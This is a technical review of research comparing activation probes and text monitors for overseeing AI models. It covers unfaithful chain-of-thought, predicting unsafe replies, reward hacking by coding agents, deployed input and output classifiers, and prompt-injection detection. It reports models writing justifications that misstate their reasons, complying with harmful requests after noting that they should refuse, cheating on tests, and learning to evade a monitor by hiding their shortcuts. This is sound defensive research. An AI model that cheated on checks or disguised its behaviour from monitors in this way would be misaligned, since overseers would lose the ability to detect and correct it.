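Activations add most when a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it does next. In open reasoning models with weakened safety training, a simple probe on activations from the reasoning was better at predicting whether the final reply would be safe than people or language models who read the text. Activations often reveal the answer to an easy question before the model has written any reasoning, but the model works out the answer to a hard question as it reasons, and a text monitor can follow this almost as closely as a probe. Text monitors are also good at catching agents that cheat on programming tasks, as long as the monitors see the full reasoning.

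### How written reasoning can mislead

A chain of thought is text that the model produces, not a record of its computation. Attention can carry information from the prompt to the answer without that information appearing in the chain of thought. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct final answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards keep the text relevant but give the model little incentive to state when it has reached an answer.

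A chain of thought can also misstate the reasons for an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes earlier experiments that show this. In one, researchers added hints to test questions, and models disclosed that they had used a hint less than 20% of the time. In another, models leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" on pairs of opposite questions ("Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?") and wrote justifications for whatever they answered.

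To test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers can insert an error and check whether the model becomes less sure of the right answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, removed all the later ones, and calculated

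loss = 100 × (margin with correct steps − margin with the error) / |margin with correct steps|

The margin is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. If an error cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%, and if the margin rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50%.

On grade-school maths, the average loss was about 96 for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma, so all three relied on their written reasoning. On logic puzzles, the average loss was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, and its negative loss means that errors in the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. A text monitor that checked Gemma's steps would have revealed little about how it reached its answers.

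The paper also reports that steps after the first 70% to 85% of the chain hardly affect the answer. The evidence is uneven, because on the logic puzzles the most influential step for two of the three models was the last of 16.

### Predicting whether a reply will be safe

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared how well people, text monitors and probes could predict from a model's reasoning about a harmful request whether its final reply would be safe. They used five open reasoning models, three from the s1.1 series (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model. Fine-tuning on reasoning tasks had made models like these less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one case, s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the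 instructions anyway.

The requests came from three collections, StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Chan and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model reply from that point, so a single request produced many examples. Each collection's own evaluator labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. The probe took the final-layer activation at the last token of the reasoning so far, reduced it to 50 numbers and applied logistic regression.

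The table gives F1 scores for s1.1-7B with 500 tokens of reasoning. Safe replies, the rarer kind, are the positive class.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| The collection's harm evaluator, applied to the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
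| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

The probe beat the best text monitor by 9 to 19 points here, and by 6 to 12 points on StrongReject for the other four models. But on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the harm evaluator beat the probe for one of the two DeepSeek models (61.1 against 54.2) and did about equally well for the other. Part of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a better-placed threshold.

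The probe also outperformed stronger readers in a smaller test with 60 examples. After training on 100 labelled cases, it had a higher F1 than GPT-4.1 with the same cases in its prompt, and it beat seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied the labelled cases did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

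Reasoning about a harmful request often contains both warnings and plans, so harmful content in it is weak evidence of whether the reply will follow the warnings or the plans. The probe also reads activations at the point where the reply is about to begin. This may help, since Yin and colleagues found that a signal for refusal can disappear in the last few tokens of the reasoning.

Chan and colleagues then applied the probe to unfinished reasoning. Its F1 rose in roughly a straight line, from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, whether the model had 500 or 4,000 tokens to think. Most of the text monitors scored close to 50 after reading the finished text, so the activations before the reasoning were about as informative as that text, although the two figures come from separate tests.

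Replies further ahead were harder to predict. Probes trained to forecast the reply the model would give 50 sentences later had an F1 of 50 to 60 if they had seen 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 if they had seen five or fewer. Probes trained only to predict the immediate reply predicted distant replies better than probes trained to do so. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the early reasoning largely settles whether the model will comply.

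The models in this study had no further safety training after they learned to reason, though commercial models usually do. Such training might make the chain of thought a better safety signal. The study also covers only refusals of harmful requests.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested whether ordinary chat models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the activation at the colon. For each layer, they built a difference-of-means probe, whose direction w runs from the average activation before "no" answers to the average before "yes" answers. They scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its activation and w. They shuffled which option was A and which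 was B, so the probe had to predict the meaning of the answer rather than its letter.

The next table averages the results over the five models and compares them with how much reasoning improved the models' accuracy.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Average AUROC of the probe | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
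| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe was nearly perfect on questions where reasoning didn't help and weakest on logic questions, where models often needed it. But the relationship is loose, because sports questions benefited from reasoning about as much as logic questions did, but their answers were much easier to predict.

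The best-scoring probes can't have been only detecting the correct answer, although a probe could do well on such tasks that way because the models were usually right. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 87% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a probe that did only that would have an AUROC of about 0.87 for predicting the model's answers. The actual probe reached 1.000, so it also predicted the model's mistakes.

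To test whether the activations cause the answer as well as predict it, the researchers added multiples of w to them while the model wrote, pushing it towards the opposite answer. For every model and task, this changed answers more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. The difference was greatest in the two largest models. Some of the altered replies contained made-up facts that fit the new answer, including a claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others contained true facts but ended with a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

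This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had chosen its answer beforehand. The researchers steered the model at every token after the prompt, including those in the answer, so the steering could have directly affected the choice of the final word. To separate the two explanations, they would have to stop steering before the answer begins. They also tried the method on one reasoning model, where a probe had some success at predicting answers but steering rarely changed them.

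An early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task, where answers were among the most predictable. A probe on the prompt can predict what a model will answer if its reasoning goes as usual, but it can miss a change that happens during the reasoning.

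### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues followed answers through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

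- an attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average over the text so far
- a forced answer, for which they cut off the reasoning and had the model choose an option at once
- a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate an answer

On the easy recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the hard science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and text monitor's rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard set. For gpt-oss, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the two improved at somewhat different rates even on hard questions.

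Model size matters in the same way as difficulty. On the recall questions, the answer was easier to predict at the start of larger models' reasoning, probably because they already had the relevant facts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, predictions started near chance and improved sharply in the second half of the reasoning.

The gap on easy questions is partly due to the text monitor's instructions. The monitor had to report whether the model had indicated an answer, and the "N/A" option discouraged it from working one out itself. A monitor allowed to answer the question would probably have predicted many of the model's replies to easy questions from the start, because both would usually be right.

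Some later reasoning is also genuine even when the probe is confident early. In 215 of 522 easy questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 90% confidence or more throughout. In the other 307, the reasoning contained second thoughts or sudden realisations about twice as often per step as in those 215. One question asked for the output of a line of Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2, then switched when the model identified the difference between the versions, so a monitor that stopped reading at 90% would have recorded the wrong answer.

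Stopping early still works well on average. Ending the reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy on the recall questions and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

The type of probe mattered here. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, although they worked for Chan and colleagues and for Cox and colleagues, who always probed at a natural boundary, such as the end of a sentence or of the prompt. At an arbitrary point in a long chain of thought, the current token may carry no trace of the answer, so the probe has to draw on earlier tokens.

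### The final answer or the next word

A probe that predicts the final answer during reasoning may only be detecting the name the model is about to write. Reasoning often names several candidates, and just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. If that name is also the final answer, the probe will appear to have detected a decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer by probing the token just before it named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. On synthetic logic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while the second was right only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Results for Llama-3.1-8B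 were similar. In Qwen, accuracy at predicting the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

An intervention supports this interpretation. When the researchers replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's, the model wrote the second candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

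The result reversed for a reasoning model on general-knowledge questions. In Qwen3-8B, probes beat a simple guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the model's final answer and by 23 when predicting the next option it would mention. The final-answer probe was already 40 points better than guessing before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. The early signals that Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions are therefore probably real forecasts of the final answer. Han and colleagues can't say why the results differ between the two settings, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed together.

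On the synthetic puzzles, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted Qwen3.5-4B's answers no better than chance, even though the model solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. A developer can check in advance whether such a probe is likely to work by having the model answer without reasoning and by sampling several chains of thought for each prompt. If the answers stay the same, the probe has a good chance of predicting them, and monitoring the reasoning will add little. Otherwise, the monitor needs to follow the reasoning. Probing later isn't always better, though, since most of the probes for evaluation awareness got worse once the reasoning began.

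### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by deleting a test that the code fails. Whether an agent does this will often depend on what happens during the task, so it may be hard to predict from the prompt alone.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with up to three turns each. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts by whether they contained a shortcut, and a rule labelled the rest. The researchers compared monitors by how well they ranked cheating attempts above honest ones on the same problem. A probe on the original prompt would score 0.5 on this test, which is chance level, because both kinds of attempt start from the same prompt.

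| What the monitor uses | AUROC | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Activations while the agent writes | 0.987 | 3.2 ms |
| Activations from a second pass over the finished files | 0.998 | 31.6 ms |
| Activations after a follow-up question about the files | 0.993 | 30.8 ms |
| 22 features of the finished files, without activations | 0.985 | 1.2 ms |
| Activations while writing, plus the file features | 0.997 | 8.4 ms |
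| Qwen3-8B as a text monitor, without training | 0.785 | 35.7 ms |

The follow-up method comes from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). Like the follow-up probes for deception, it uses a forced reply, which here is always "Yes". Once the files are finished, the probe's position makes little difference, and a simple classifier that inspects the code does almost as well as any probe. Activations are more useful before the agent finishes. Three-quarters of the way through the last turn, a probe on the agent's writing had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a follow-up question asked at the same point.

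The text monitor's average was low because it scored 0.672 when the agent had permission to edit the tests. It scored 0.995 when the tests were read-only. An untrained judge may not count a permitted edit as cheating, so clearer instructions might have helped more than access to activations.

The timing of the signal varies between models. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of reward hacking and used probes to score every token of their reasoning. The signal was strongest early in Llama and late in Qwen, while in Falcon the timing depended on the proportion of training examples that involved hacking. The probes learned to distinguish a model trained to hack from one that wasn't, so a high score could reflect the training rather than a hack in progress.

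In long tasks, the change over time can be more informative than any single reading. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a direction from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, without any examples of cheating. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In runs where the model cheated, its score along this direction rose over the ten turns before it did so. The size of the rise separated cheating runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.77. A fixed threshold would have worked poorly, because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. In gpt-oss-20b, the score was high in every failing run, whether or not the model cheated.

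### What text monitors do better

The strongest evidence for monitoring written reasoning comes from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of programming environments that agents can exploit. GPT-5.4 read complete records of agents' work and separated cheating from legitimate attempts with an AUROC of 0.97. With the agents' commentary removed, leaving only their commands and the results, the AUROC fell to 0.92, and the share of cheating caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 82% to 44%. Written reasoning is therefore valuable evidence, even though models sometimes leave things out. Agents can be open about cheating, as when gpt-oss-20b, after 23 failed attempts at one problem, wrote in its reasoning that it might cheat and named the forbidden function it could use.

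A text monitor can point to the sentence that led to its verdict, so a reviewer has something to check, while a probe returns only a number. The monitor's explanation may still be wrong. Text monitors also work when a model's activations are unavailable, such as when a company uses the model through another company's service.

A developer can upgrade a text monitor by swapping in a stronger judge model, with little other work and no new labelled data. An ordinary probe is tied to the activations of one model, so when that model changes, the developer may have to collect labels, choose a layer and train again. Bakker and Louizos reduced this work by describing each activation by its angles to a shared set of examples, so that a probe trained on one model could run on another. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance (0.5). For a probe with an AUROC of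 0.90, that means at least 0.84 on the new model. But on one set of safety prompts, the average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 even when the researchers chose the source model carefully.

Stronger judges can't recover information that never reaches the text. According to Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, probes built by Bergen and colleagues (2026) caught reward hacks that monitors of the chain of thought missed. Text is also easier to disguise than activations when a model trains against the monitor. Jiang and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B whenever a word-frequency classifier flagged its code. The model learned to cheat in code with few comments, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. A probe not used in the training still caught 96% of these shortcuts. Not every monitor that works without activations has this weakness, since a penalty based on the structure of the code also held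 up, and a language model would be harder to fool than a word-frequency classifier.

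## How do deployed monitors divide the work between input and output?

Developers mostly divide the work by how much compute each monitor needs. A probe scores all the traffic, and a language model checks the small share that the probe flags. Google's published probes for Gemini read only the input. Anthropic first used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, then moved to monitors that score the whole exchange while the model writes the reply, because some harmful replies look harmless without the prompt. For agents, probes can check each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

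### What an alarm can do at each stage

An alarm on the prompt lets a service refuse before the model writes anything, or send the request to a stricter model. The user sees no harmful text, and a refusal saves the compute needed to generate a reply. But the service has to act on the request alone, so it may block a question that the model would have answered safely.

If a monitor raises an alarm during the reply, the service can stop the reply midway. The service can also keep the user from seeing the start of the reply by holding text back until the monitor has scored it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, explains that a probe can produce its score while the model is generating, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one pass of its own.

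A review after the reply is sent comes too late to block it, but the reviewer has the complete text and can take longer. The service can still suspend an account or investigate an agent's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both real-time classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its released models to block prohibited cyber activity, and offline monitoring of the company's own use of its most advanced agents.

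### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 95 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. With a rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, and about 9% of its alarms are real.

If every alarm blocks a reply, the 1% monitor wrongly refuses 10,000 users. If an alarm only triggers a second check, the same monitor is very useful, because the compute-heavy second check runs on about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. If the second monitor clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones, the service wrongly blocks about 500 conversations and stops 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The second monitor loses about five real cases and can't recover the five the first missed.

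Monitors are especially prone to false alarms in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. One remedy is to treat some users differently, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does by offering qualifying security professionals access with fewer blocking classifiers.

### Why prompts came first

Anthropic's system in early 2025 used one classifier on the prompt and another on the reply alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to replace such classifiers with something that needed less compute. They chose to work on prompts because a prompt classifier processes the same text as the main model, so it can reuse the main model's computation. Prompts also contain the vast majority of the tokens the service processes, so reducing compute there matters most.

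One study trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. Mean-pooled probes tend to miss short dangerous passages in long prompts.

Two other designs did much better. Their results fell between those of separate classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. One design keeps a moving average of the token scores, much as AERIC does, and takes the highest value of that average.

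The other design ends the prompt with a suffix that asks whether the request is harmful, and reads the activation at the suffix's last token. The suffix resembles the follow-up questions that help deception probes, but it comes before the reply. It takes extra computation and can delay the first word of the reply. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to keep the suffix out of the conversation. The software adds it to a temporary copy of the stored keys and values, reads the activation once, and discards the copy.

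### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found that probes that worked well on short prompts could fail on long ones. They built input probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, trained most of them only on short prompts, and tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
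|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

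An attention probe learns which tokens to count most, but it can still fail on long prompts. Its weights must add up to 1, so a token's share shrinks as the prompt grows. Suppose a revealing token has a raw weight of e^8, or about 2,981, and every other token has a raw weight of 1. The revealing token gets 2,981 / 3,980, or 75% of the total, in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

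MultiMax avoids this by taking the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adding up the results. Like other forms of maximum pooling, it can be swayed by one odd token, and the 20-head version flagged most of the harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest. A harmful passage is then averaged with only a few neighbouring tokens, and one odd token has less influence.

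Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs found another good design that also used maximums.

The selected probe still missed 26% of conversations that became malicious only over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor. It also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them, compared with 21% for Flash. These figures depend on the threshold, which the researchers set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

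Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a monitor could flag a reply partway through, and they describe probing outputs as an important next step. Their results therefore show how to probe long inputs, but not whether probing inputs works better than probing outputs.

### Scoring the whole exchange

Anthropic's next system judged the output in light of the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for doing so. A reply can use words whose harmful meaning is clear only from the prompt, so a classifier that sees only the reply may let it through. Harm that is hard to recognise in a prompt can also become obvious once the model starts answering.

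Their exchange classifier, a fine-tuned language model, scores the prompt and then keeps scoring as the reply is written. Testers trying to get past the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system, which had separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute than the old pair, which led the researchers to try probes.

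Training a probe to score an unfinished reply is difficult because each label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 0.5. The researchers avoided this with two changes. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, and they gave each position a weight that depends on the averaged score z:

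weight at position t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

The training loss is the weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each position. For example, an exchange with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2 has weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the first two positions add almost nothing to the loss. If it is harmless, nearly all the loss comes from the third position, which the probe wrongly scored as harmful and where the cross-entropy is 2.13. The loss therefore matches how the monitor works in use, since one confident false alarm is enough to stop a reply.

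During use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. It uses activations from every layer of the main model, and its accuracy fell when it was given fewer layers. Even so, it takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

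To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to flag 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. At that setting, the probe stopped nearly as many harmful replies as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, apparently because the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes.

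The final system uses the probe on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

The paper contrasts this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but in its own comparison on production traffic, the old pair of classifiers flagged only 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The probe's main benefit is therefore that it uses less compute, not that it refuses less often. There is little evidence that it is also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but at the exchange classifier's rate they would have expected only about 1.8.

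### Choosing what to check twice

In the 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the cost of a two-stage monitor as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the main model, a second monitor that costs 25%, and f at 5.5%, the total is 0.1% + 1.4%, or about 1.5%. Almost all of that comes from the second monitor, so a better probe saves money mainly by sending it fewer harmless cases.

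Anthropic's systems send on every case that scores above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe alone decides cases that score above the upper one or below the lower one, and a language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues use probes to detect high-stakes conversations, send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a second monitor, and average the two scores. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets, but at a 1% false positive rate they caught too few cases to work alone. They caught many more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which may be acceptable for a first filter. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor that ran on 40% of cases worked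 as well as running that monitor on every case.

The median rule probably wouldn't transfer to ordinary traffic. Half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median falls among typical harmless conversations, and the second monitor would review those instead of borderline ones. A threshold near the top of the score range makes more sense for such traffic.

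A two-stage system misses any case that its first stage doesn't flag. This is particularly risky when the first stage is a probe that reads only the final prompt token, because such probes miss many disguised requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a weak first filter sometimes improved accuracy on a fixed test set, because it removed false alarms that the stronger monitor would have raised. They warn that this benefit may disappear when people deliberately look for requests that the first filter won't flag.

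### Instructions planted in tool results

An agent reads emails, web pages and files written by other people, and some may contain instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. This is called indirect prompt injection. A probe can check for injections while the agent processes a tool result, earlier than probes for the agent's own sabotage, which check what it has done.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, probed eight open models for signs of prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. Before each agent response, they read the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The best linear probes predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injection, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, even when the applications, injection style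 and agent instructions were all new to the probes.

In the two models where the researchers compared positions, the signal was strongest near that marker. It could last through the model's reasoning but was weaker after the model had written its next tool call. For this purpose, the end of reading seems a better place to probe than the end of writing, and probing there also leaves time to prevent the action.

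A model can carry this signal and still obey the injection. Dong and colleagues therefore had the software add a short warning about injections to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. In difficult tests, this cut the rate of successful injections in Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the warning at every turn worked about as well, but the agent then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the probe triggered it. Anthropic describes a similar approach for its browser agent, in which classifiers look for planted commands and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find one.

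The high AUROCs are less impressive than they look. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) trained a classifier on seven simple facts about the conversation, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. Without using any activations, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer, so these facts help predict them. Dong and colleagues treated good scores on new settings as a sign that their probe didn't depend on shortcuts, but a probe that relied on a shortcut present in both the training and test data would also score well.

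Kale and Vishwanath then compared each injection with harmless text at the same point in the same task. They also retrained the probe with matched examples of the first two kinds in the table and with injections stripped of their usual formatting. The table shows the share of harmless cases flagged at the default threshold of 0.5, taking the median across six models.

| Harmless case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
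|---|---|---|---|
| Same point without the injection | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the injection's format | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. In familiar applications, matched training reduced the number of second checks from about 315,000 to 74,000 per million tool results. At one second per check, that reduces checking time from 88 hours to 21.

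The threshold matters as much as the training. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the standard and retrained probes needed about the same number of checks. The retrained probe caught 95% of the injections that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. Most of that gain came from the new classifier, which caught 91% even with the standard data.

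New applications were harder. At the default threshold, the retrained probe still raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of injections without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. A developer can reduce this problem without any examples of injections by setting the threshold on normal tool results from the new application. But the standard probe then caught 87% of successful injections and the retrained probe 74%, so matched training isn't always the better choice once the threshold is strict.

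### After a model update

Developers often change a model after deployment, which can make its probes less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four properties on two open models and tested them, without retraining, after 12 kinds of update. The probes read the last token of the prompt.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, did little harm to the probes. The median drop in AUROC was at most 0.006, and only about 2% of tests showed a drop of 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning did much more harm. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning tests and ended up below 0.70 in 14% of them. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized.

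Even a small fall in AUROC can matter when false alarms have to be rare. For the probe that detected harmful prompts, the median loss of AUROC across all updates was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. The most stable were what Duan calls refusal-compliance probes, but their labels separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, so their stability is little evidence of how stable probes that predict whether a model will refuse would be.

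Fine-tuning may weaken probes on replies more than probes on prompts. In a small comparison of 12 cases, it reduced AUROC by 0.082 for replies and 0.030 for prompts. A developer who scores the whole exchange should therefore test performance on prompts and replies separately after an update.

The information usually survives the update in a different direction of activation space. When Duan retrained probes on the new activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies it before the original probe:

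score = old probe(map × new activation)

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A case counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a fairly loose standard, so a developer would still need to check the repaired probe at the false positive rate the service uses.
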